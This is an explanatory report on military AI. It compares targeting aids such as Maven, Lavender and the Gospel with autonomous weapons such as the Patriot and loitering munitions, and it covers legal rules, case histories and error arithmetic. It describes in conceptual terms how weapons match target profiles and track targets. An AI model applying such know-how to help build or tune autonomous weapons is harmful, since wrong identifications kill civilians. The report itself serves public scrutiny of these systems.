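# Targeting Aids With Human Approval and Weapons That Fire Without It

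## What separates a targeting aid from a weapon that fires on its own?

A targeting aid is military software that sorts intelligence, nominates possible targets or suggests a strike, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has switched it on, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. Specialists call targeting aids "decision-support systems", and campaigners often call autonomous weapons "killer robots". In public debate, people tend to call both "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit in *Stop Saying "AI"* because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another.

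Targeting aids and weapons that fire on their own both predate the current interest in AI. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on large decision trees that people wrote by hand. A landmine, which some classifications count as an autonomous weapon, needs no software. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, has widened what both can do. Targeting aids can now merge satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted calls and social-media posts, and weapons may come to recognise objects or individual people in crowded, changing surroundings.

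Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the fullest comparison of the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and armaments. They compare where each one acts, how its mistakes lead to harm, and what legal questions follow.

### Where each one acts in the targeting cycle

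Militaries plan and carry out attacks in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases. A commander might, for example, want to stop the shelling of a town.

In phase one, commanders set the goals, such as silencing the guns, perhaps without cutting the town's only road. Software plays little direct part in this. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support for setting goals more an aspiration than a fact, although computer wargames may shape those goals indirectly.

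In phase two, staff produce the target list. They identify guns, ammunition stores and command posts, and match each with a means of attack. Targeting aids reportedly already do this kind of work. A program may compare a person's movements and contacts with those of suspected fighters and nominate that person as a target. Other programs help to choose a munition, and some commentators want software to improve estimates of harm to nearby civilians and buildings.

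In phase three, forces find the listed targets and attack them. A targeting aid can still help, for example by alerting operators when a tracked person reaches a given place or by showing which weapon is available. An autonomous weapon acts only in this phase, when it identifies, selects and attacks targets.

In phase four, assessment, staff check whether the strike destroyed the guns and what else it hit. Aids can contribute to the damage estimate and the after-action report, and staff often go back to the list because of what they find.

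The phases overlap in practice, and a decision to use force can begin in any of the first three. A targeting aid therefore influences more of the decision than an autonomous weapon does, even though it fires nothing. An officer who approves a strike in phase three may be choosing from a list that software shaped days earlier, and cannot approve or reject any target the software left off.

### In, on and out of the loop

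A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can step in during the engagement.

The practical difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overwhelmed or cut off, the attack is put on hold when that operator is in the loop, but goes ahead when the operator is only on the loop. A supervised weapon is therefore still an autonomous weapon. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, its operator may be able to override it, but it can function without the operator. The value of the override also depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

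"In the loop" describes a procedure but doesn't specify how long the person looked, what information they had, or whether they could realistically have refused.

### Three legal rules, applied at different moments

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs attacks with either kind of system. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and never at civilian property or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
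- **Proportionality:** attackers may not strike when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the rules.

The users of an autonomous weapon make their judgements about distinction and proportionality before they activate it, and those judgements may be out of date by the time it fires. A road that was empty at activation may be full of refugees an hour later. The original assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon runs and the busier the area is.

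The user of a targeting aid should have the advantage of judging at the moment of approval, but that judgement relies on information that software has assembled. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice erodes the case-by-case checking expected under the law. They also find a gap in the procedures. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This duty plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear how far it covers targeting aids.

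### How a mistake turns into harm

An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance, such as "attack any radar of this type inside this area during the next two hours". Engineers and planners express that decision as a target profile, the set of sensor signatures that the weapon treats as a target. The weapon then applies the decision to a particular object. If a civilian vehicle fits the profile (a false positive), the weapon attacks it unless something prevents the attack. Blanchard and Bruun call this a direct risk.

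The risk from a targeting aid is indirect. If the aid misidentifies a vehicle, the error appears on a screen or in a list, and harm follows only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it. The aid can also mislead people about things other than the target, for instance by wrongly indicating that no civilians are nearby.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the human step is worth. Suppose a system puts forward *N* targets, a share *f* of them are false positives, and reviewers reject a share *c* of those false positives. If forces attack everything the reviewers accept, the number of mistaken attacks is

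*N* × *f* × (1 − *c*).

For an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, *c* is zero. In an invented example with 100 targets, one in ten of them wrong, reviewers who catch half the errors reduce mistaken attacks from ten to five. If the aid lets the same staff handle 400 targets with the same error rate, mistaken attacks rise to 20, even though the reviewers are exactly as good as before.

Blanchard and Bruun raise a concern close to that second calculation. Faster targeting means more attacks in a short period, and less time for better information to arrive before each one. It may well lower *c* too, since hurried people check less. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can also lower *c*. At the extreme, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the operator passively approves whatever the software recommends, and the targeting aid is in effect an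 autonomous weapon.

The two kinds of risk call for different safeguards. For an autonomous weapon, designers and commanders restrict the types of target, the area and the running time beforehand, or give a supervisor a way to stop it. Users of a targeting aid need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore a wrong output, and a kill switch does not help them do that if they cannot check where a recommendation came from.

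### One system, two settings

A targeting aid and a weapon that fires on its own are often the same machine in different modes. The American MIM-104 Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has both a manual and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the human operator carries out the engagement. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target independently of the operator. The crew can switch between modes, and they need auto-fire when missiles arrive faster than people can respond. Errors can be serious, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

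Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's classification can depend more on how a force configures it, and on the force's rules of engagement and command arrangements, than on any built-in property. They would look at the conditions of use, the system's connections to other equipment, and who has to authorise what. Connections matter because some experimental programmes link targeting software directly to fire control, so the software cues a weapon automatically. This removes some of the delay in which a person might have noticed an error.

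According to Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", able to complete a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. By that account, users keep a human in the loop even though the weapon is capable of autonomous attack.

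This complicates regulation, because an inspector who examined a Patriot battery or an Altius could establish what it can do, but not how its crew operated it on a given night.

### The definitions in US Directive 3000.09

Much of the public debate uses terms from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a US Department of Defense policy. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a version that, in the view of Human Rights Watch (2023), revised the original without radically changing it. The central definition barely changed. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quoted the 2012 wording as covering weapons that act without further intervention "by a human operator", which the 2023 version changed to "by an operator".

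The directive has three categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system**, after somebody has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and halt an engagement.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

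Just Security roughly matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised one to a human on the loop. If nobody could stop an autonomous weapon during the engagement, the human would be out of the loop. Human Rights Watch cites the remotely operated armed drone as an example of a semi-autonomous system.

The distinction depends on the word "select", and the test is whether a person chose the specific target or group of targets. How sophisticated the weapon's guidance is and whether anyone can call it back are separate matters.

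### Four borderline cases

A landmine explodes without anyone's approval. Its target profile is crude, since anyone who puts enough weight on the plate fits it, whether soldier or child. On a functional reading, a landmine is an autonomous weapon with the human out of the loop. The objection is that a mine does not search for anything, so it is a stretch to say that it selects targets. The directive excludes mines from its scope, so the question does not arise under it.

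**A missile that a pilot has locked onto a target** is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the target. It steers itself after launch and often can't be recalled, but the directive places "fire and forget" missiles in the semi-autonomous category. Being unable to intervene after launch does not make a weapon autonomous, since nobody can recall a bullet either. Missiles that lock on only after launch are harder to classify. For those, the directive relies on crews to use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the intended target when it switches on.

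A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar emissions and attacks their source. Its users choose an area and a kind of target, and the Harpy selects the specific radar. Just Security considers it "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, though that qualifier seems overcautious. The Harpy is less alarming than a drone that hunts people because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. This helps with distinction between military and civilian targets but does little for proportionality, since the signal doesn't show who is near the antenna.

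A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link is semi-autonomous if a human operator had already selected the target. If it loses the link before anyone has selected a target, and then looks for one itself, it is acting as an autonomous weapon. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and terminal guidance, software that steers a munition over the last stretch, lets the drone carry on. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing the connection, but an operator flew the weapon for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Wood and colleagues' scheme also separates this "last mile targeting" from control of systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

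Real operations can fall between those two descriptions. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but software may have chosen the targets within each group. According to Just Security, the drones had onboard software that let them adjust course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets by camera, and detonate on impact.

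The directive permits that for a "specific target group", its least settled phrase. Its examples are narrow: a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks, a particular flotilla. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the group the commander approved no longer exists as a group and the directive does not say how tightly bounded a group must be. Under a broad enough reading, a weapon could do nearly everything an autonomous weapon does and still be labeled semi-autonomous.

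### Was the directive revised in 2026?

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), relaying the Washington Post, wrote that the Pentagon was still revising the directive and that the government had published no new version by late September. The 2023 definitions were therefore still the public ones.

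The pending update has also prompted a proposal to redefine autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the object that flies and explodes, even though command software increasingly chooses the target. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that directs one.

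On that wording, a program that assigned targets to a hundred simple drones without human approval would count as an autonomous weapon, even if no single drone did. That seems right, and it follows from the directive's test. CSIS goes further and would apply the directive to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that nominates a target for a human officer to approve could also fit that description. The directive would then cover many targeting aids as well as autonomous weapons, and the distinction between them would depend entirely on whether the officer's approval counts as an intervention.

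## How does a targeting aid turn data into a recommended strike?

An officer who approves a strike sees the result of many earlier steps by software and people. Blanchard and Bruun divide the software's work into describing (flagging a relevant image, for instance), predicting (where enemy troops will go) and recommending (which weapon to use). The American Maven Smart System, which US officials have demonstrated in public, mostly describes and recommends.

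The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video, because drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then became the main contractor. The project produced a platform called the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

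### One target's path through Maven

Suppose an enemy crew parks a mobile missile launcher beside a road. The steps in this invented example come from public demonstrations and accounts of exercises.

Maven takes in drone and satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since risen significantly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts had once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

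A computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures, then searches the images, or each frame of a video, and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, about an early version that the military sent to Somalia. The boxes flickered because the model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next, and the analysts soon stopped using it. An analyst still has to confirm or correct each label. The box is only a guess about what kind of object the pixels show, and the analyst can't tell from it who is in the house behind the launcher.

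Next, Maven puts the detection on a shared map with data from other sources. A radio intercept from the same spot, or a radar image taken at night, may strengthen the identification. The map also shows the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians in the area. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Combining sources doesn't correct errors in them, so an out-of-date record can mislead officers even when the detection is good. People briefed on a preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that such a record led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

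After the analyst nominates the launcher as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit it. In the public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports from a talk by Stanley that Maven can also suggest the direction of attack and the munition. None of the criteria in the demonstrations concerns civilian harm, so whoever approves the strike has to weigh that as well.

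The request for approval goes up the chain of command inside the same program. If the commander agrees, the user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces the process from the intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human took part. Software replaced the human at three of them and left the human supervising at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes this from Manson's book and argues that such detections narrow the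 gap between assisted and fully automated targeting.

Many targets don't come from a targeting aid. A naval base doesn't move, and planners may have listed it years before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that Central Command maintains such lists, that military lawyers examine them, and that people review the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. AI currently helps the military mostly with targets that are moving or weren't identified beforehand.

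### What language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified military networks. Claude then supplied Maven's language features. Published accounts disagree about how close those features come to choosing targets.

In the most modest accounts, Claude works with text. Albergotti writes that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes it putting intelligence reports into plain language. CSIS describes a wider role, in which analysts can ask questions in ordinary English and language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections made by computer-vision software. The models also help with paperwork, such as checking which intelligence the US may show to an ally.

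Klare describes the largest role for the combined system, saying commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare adds that after an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. But the New York Times wrote in March 2026 that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Manson, in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), likewise said that language models weren't finding targets through computer vision, although they sped up the decisions.

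Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as creating a target. If a commander asks for every missile battery in a province in order of importance, a language model could compile the list from detections that other software had already made. The model would not have found any new batteries, but its ranking could determine which ones the force hit first. In that case, Klare's account and the Times's could both be true, though Klare's is harder to assess because the article gives no source for that passage.

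The claims about speed come from people close to the programme. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), reporting Manson's account, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Manson also said it was becoming harder to cross-check the information behind each decision.

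Claude's place in Maven became uncertain in 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. By May, according to Klare, the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

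### How many targets, and how fast?

The best-known productivity figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a celebrated American cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. However, the corps's result comes from exercises in which units fired at practice targets, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell.

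Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven's first large test in a real war came in Ukraine in 2022. The 18th Airborne Corps passed the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a phrase that avoided suggesting that Americans were picking targets. Kraus reports 70 points on some days and a record of 267. Ukraine also has its own targeting aids, including Delta and Kropyva. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes these as systems that combine battlefield sensor data, let soldiers search it, and use algorithms to make recommendations.

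The war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was much larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 6,000 in the first ten days, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, by the White House's count. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson, more cautiously, told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". That caution seems right, since an opening attack can draw on target lists that planners have built over decades. The later average is also far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could supposedly process, which suggests that something other than software limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets.

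### How often are Maven's detections right?

The published accuracy figures are old. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployments, which began in Somalia in late 2017. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

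Engineers can correct such failures by retraining the models on new pictures, as they did overnight in the early weeks of the Ukraine war. But a model's accuracy in one place does not reliably predict its accuracy in another, and none of these figures is for the version that US forces used against Iran. "Success rate" is also ambiguous, because a model can fail either by missing a real launcher or by labelling a lorry as a launcher, and only the second error puts a civilian driver on the target list.

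### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel's systems raise a harder identification problem because one of them scores people. Tanks are recognisable from above, at least in good weather, but a member of an armed group may look and live much like a neighbour who isn't one.

The Israeli military's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, had long kept a "target bank" of locations and people that it might attack. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported that analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. The process was slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software produced 100 a day.

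**The Gospel** (*Habsora* in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It combines the output of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, says that the Gospel's categories include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in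 Gaza.

Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch believes that it uses "positive unlabeled learning", a technique that an officer of Unit 8200 described in a 2023 presentation about such a tool. Engineers supply data on people whom the military already suspects and unlabelled data on everybody else. The program finds characteristics that the suspects share, then scores the rest of the population by how well they match. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a score. Frequent changes of address or phone number can also raise it, although civilians also move house and lose their phones during a war.

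The program is trained without a set of confirmed civilians, so its mistakes are hard to count. An unlabelled person with a high score might be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian whose habits resemble a fighter's. The labels can also be wrong. Fortune (2024), summarising the first press report on Lavender, writes that the training data included some civil defence workers.

Human Rights Watch reports that officers set how high a person's score must be before they can mark that person for attack. Lavender's list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

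**Where's Daddy** supplies the place and time for a strike. It tracks the phones of people the military has already marked as targets and alerts an operator when one of them enters a particular location, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function. The alert shows that a phone has arrived, but the target may have sold, lent or swapped it. Human Rights Watch also considers the usual ways of locating phones too imprecise for such attacks.

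Software also helped to estimate how many other people were there. One soldier told the Post that the unit used such a program before a campaign to bomb about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mobile-phone mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone. A building still full of people could also get a green light if most of the district had left.

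### How closely did officers check Lavender's names?

The news site +972 first described Lavender in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the central claims. Early in the war, officers were allowed to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male, even though the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Fortune said it could not verify these accounts.

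The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that its software selects targets. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says a person's presence in it "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify a terrorist (IDF, 2024). Under the IDF's procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must weigh the expected civilian harm before deciding whether to strike.

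"Database" and "target machine" may describe the same software. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that Lavender works like a map layer that users can switch on, showing people of interest instead of cafés. Users search it as they would any database, but software selects who appears in it, using parameters that people have set. A statement of the rules can't establish what officers did after they found a name.

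The Post's later account supports part of each version. It confirms that the process included human vetting, which took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. It also reports that at the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, instead of two. Sometimes the only check was that the target was male. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that the military had first cut the intelligence work in half, which the person considered acceptable in a war, and that "they sometimes cut all the work."

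Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting when they conclude that the early stories about reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". The Post didn't go that far. Its findings are evidence that not every review took 20 seconds, but checking that a target is male needn't take longer than that.

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes, and 185,000 hours at five hours. The Post describes a target centre with about 300 soldiers. If they split the list evenly and spent five hours on each name, each soldier would need more than 600 hours.

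Senior commanders couldn't tell from the reports they received whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they couldn't judge how much checking it needed. This mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish between the two meanings when a caller used the word.

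### Why a good classifier can produce a bad list

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for a small group. Suppose that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everybody else. It lists 27,000 fighters. But 1 percent of the 970,000 civilians is 9,700 people, so the list has 36,700 names and 26 percent of them are wrong. (The total is close to Lavender's reported 37,000 by coincidence. The inputs are invented.)

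With *F* fighters and *C* civilians, a classifier that detects a share *d* of the fighters and wrongly flags a share *w* of the civilians produces a list in which the share of false positives is

*f* = (*w* × *C*) / (*w* × *C* + *d* × *F*).

The share of the list that is wrong depends heavily on how rare fighters are. If the same territory had only 10,000 fighters, the same classifier would list 9,000 of them and 9,900 civilians, so more than half the people listed would be civilians.

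Officers can change the list by moving the threshold. A higher one removes civilians but also lets more fighters escape notice. The table keeps the original 30,000 fighters and uses invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Fighters found | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on list | Civilians on list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 5% |
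| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 29,100 | 48,500 | 63% |

The averages in the last column obscure how many of the names added by lowering the threshold are civilians. Lowering it from high to middle adds 9,000 fighters and 8,730 civilians, or about one civilian for each fighter. Lowering it from middle to low adds 2,100 fighters and 38,800 civilians, or more than 18 civilians for each fighter. An army that lowers its threshold because it is short of targets therefore adds names that are much less likely to be fighters than those it already had.

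The same arithmetic shows why "90 percent accurate" means little unless we know what it measures. If it means that 90 percent of the names on a list of 37,000 are right, about 3,700 are wrong. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, seems to read the figure this way when it says the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians. If it means that the software classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians correctly, then in the example it would list 27,000 fighters and 97,000 civilians, and 78 percent of the list would be wrong. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 97 percent of the population correctly.

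Reviewers can remove false positives before an attack, but only if their check separates civilians from fighters. Confirming that a target is male catches only cases where the software flagged a woman. Software trained on a mostly male group of militants will probably flag mostly men, and any civilian man on the list will pass that check.

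## How does a weapon choose and attack a target without confirmation?

A weapon that attacks without human confirmation has to run the checks an analyst or commander would otherwise make, and people have to write those checks before launch.

### From target profile to attack

Suppose a brigade sends a loitering munition to look for tanks on the far side of a river. Staff first load the target profile, a computer-vision model that recognises tanks. They also set the area and hours in which the munition may attack, and the minimum classification confidence required.

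The drone flies to the area and searches it with its camera. The software scores how well each detected object matches the profile, and if the score passes the threshold, it tracks the object from frame to frame. The software then checks the preset conditions, and the drone dives if the object is inside the area, the time limit hasn't passed and the score is still high enough.

Tracking is meant to filter out momentary errors. Suppose the software misidentifies a tractor as a tank in one frame out of ten, and the weapon attacks only after five tank identifications in a row. If the errors were independent, a tractor would trigger an attack in about one of every 100,000 five-frame sequences. But frames a fraction of a second apart show the tractor from nearly the same angle in the same light, so an error in one frame will probably recur in the next, and the true rate could be close to one in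 ten.

A drone also has less information than a headquarters, and a small one may have only its camera. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects autonomous weapons to handle only the last steps of target selection for the foreseeable future, because the earlier steps require more computing power and more sources of intelligence than the weapons can carry.

### Why a radar is easier to specify than a soldier

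A target profile works best when few other things match it and a match is good evidence of a military purpose. An air-defence radar transmits on certain frequencies, in pulses of a certain length and spacing, and engineers can store those values in a library. An anti-ship missile is small and fast and flies towards the ship, which very little else over open sea does.

Vehicles are harder. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a lorry full of ammunition looks like a lorry full of flour.

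A person carrying something is even harder to identify as a target. From a few hundred metres up, a rifle, a shovel and a length of pipe can each look like a dark line a few pixels long. Even software that never confused them would not settle whether the person may lawfully be attacked, because no sensor directly measures whether someone is legally protected. The law protects a farmer who owns a rifle, and it also protects a soldier who is holding one but trying to surrender.

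According to Sari, militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places.

### Ship and air defences

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Once a crew switches it on, it searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Germany's MANTIS works similarly against rockets and mortar shells. A missile flying at 300 metres per second will hit a ship 20 seconds after coming into view six kilometres away, which leaves a person little time to deliberate.

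The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Human vs. Machine* describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The essay argues that requiring approval during a mass raid could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That argument seems persuasive if nothing else in the sky resembles an attacking drone, but defenders often share their airspace with friendly aircraft.

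### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

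The board found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

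Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", but the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it launched without anyone giving an order to fire.

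Only the Hornet shootdown was a failure of an autonomous weapon, although people often describe the Tornado shootdown as one too. A human crew approved the attack on the Tornado, relying on a wrong label. The same classification software can therefore cause deaths with or without human approval.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, probably destroying all of them, and shot down two allied aircraft. That is an error rate of only about one in 20,000 flights, but the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the batteries' eleven engagements. As with the lists of suspected fighters, even a very low error rate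 can do serious harm when real targets are rare. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

### Weapons that hunt for radars, ships and tanks

Defensive guns and missiles attack things that approach, whereas a loitering munition such as the Harpy searches for its target. Its target profile, a radar signal, is still simple. The radar's crew can defeat the munition by switching the radar off, or can lure it towards a decoy transmitter, so the enemy has considerable influence over what matches the profile the attackers chose.

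Wood and colleagues put several other weapons in this class, including the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel from a group. They say these weapons make the final selection within tight limits that people have already set, unlike systems that search large, unbounded areas. Limiting the search area reduces the number of wrong objects a weapon can encounter, but it doesn't help the weapon tell a warship from a ferry.

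### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance looks similar to an observer, but software plays a smaller part in choosing the target. An operator flying a drone by video marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds the closest match in the next frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and steers to correct the difference. It repeats this many times a second until impact and does not need the radio link.

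A basic tracker follows a pattern of pixels and doesn't need to classify the object as a tank. So if the tank passes behind a tree, the tracker may switch to another object that looks similar.

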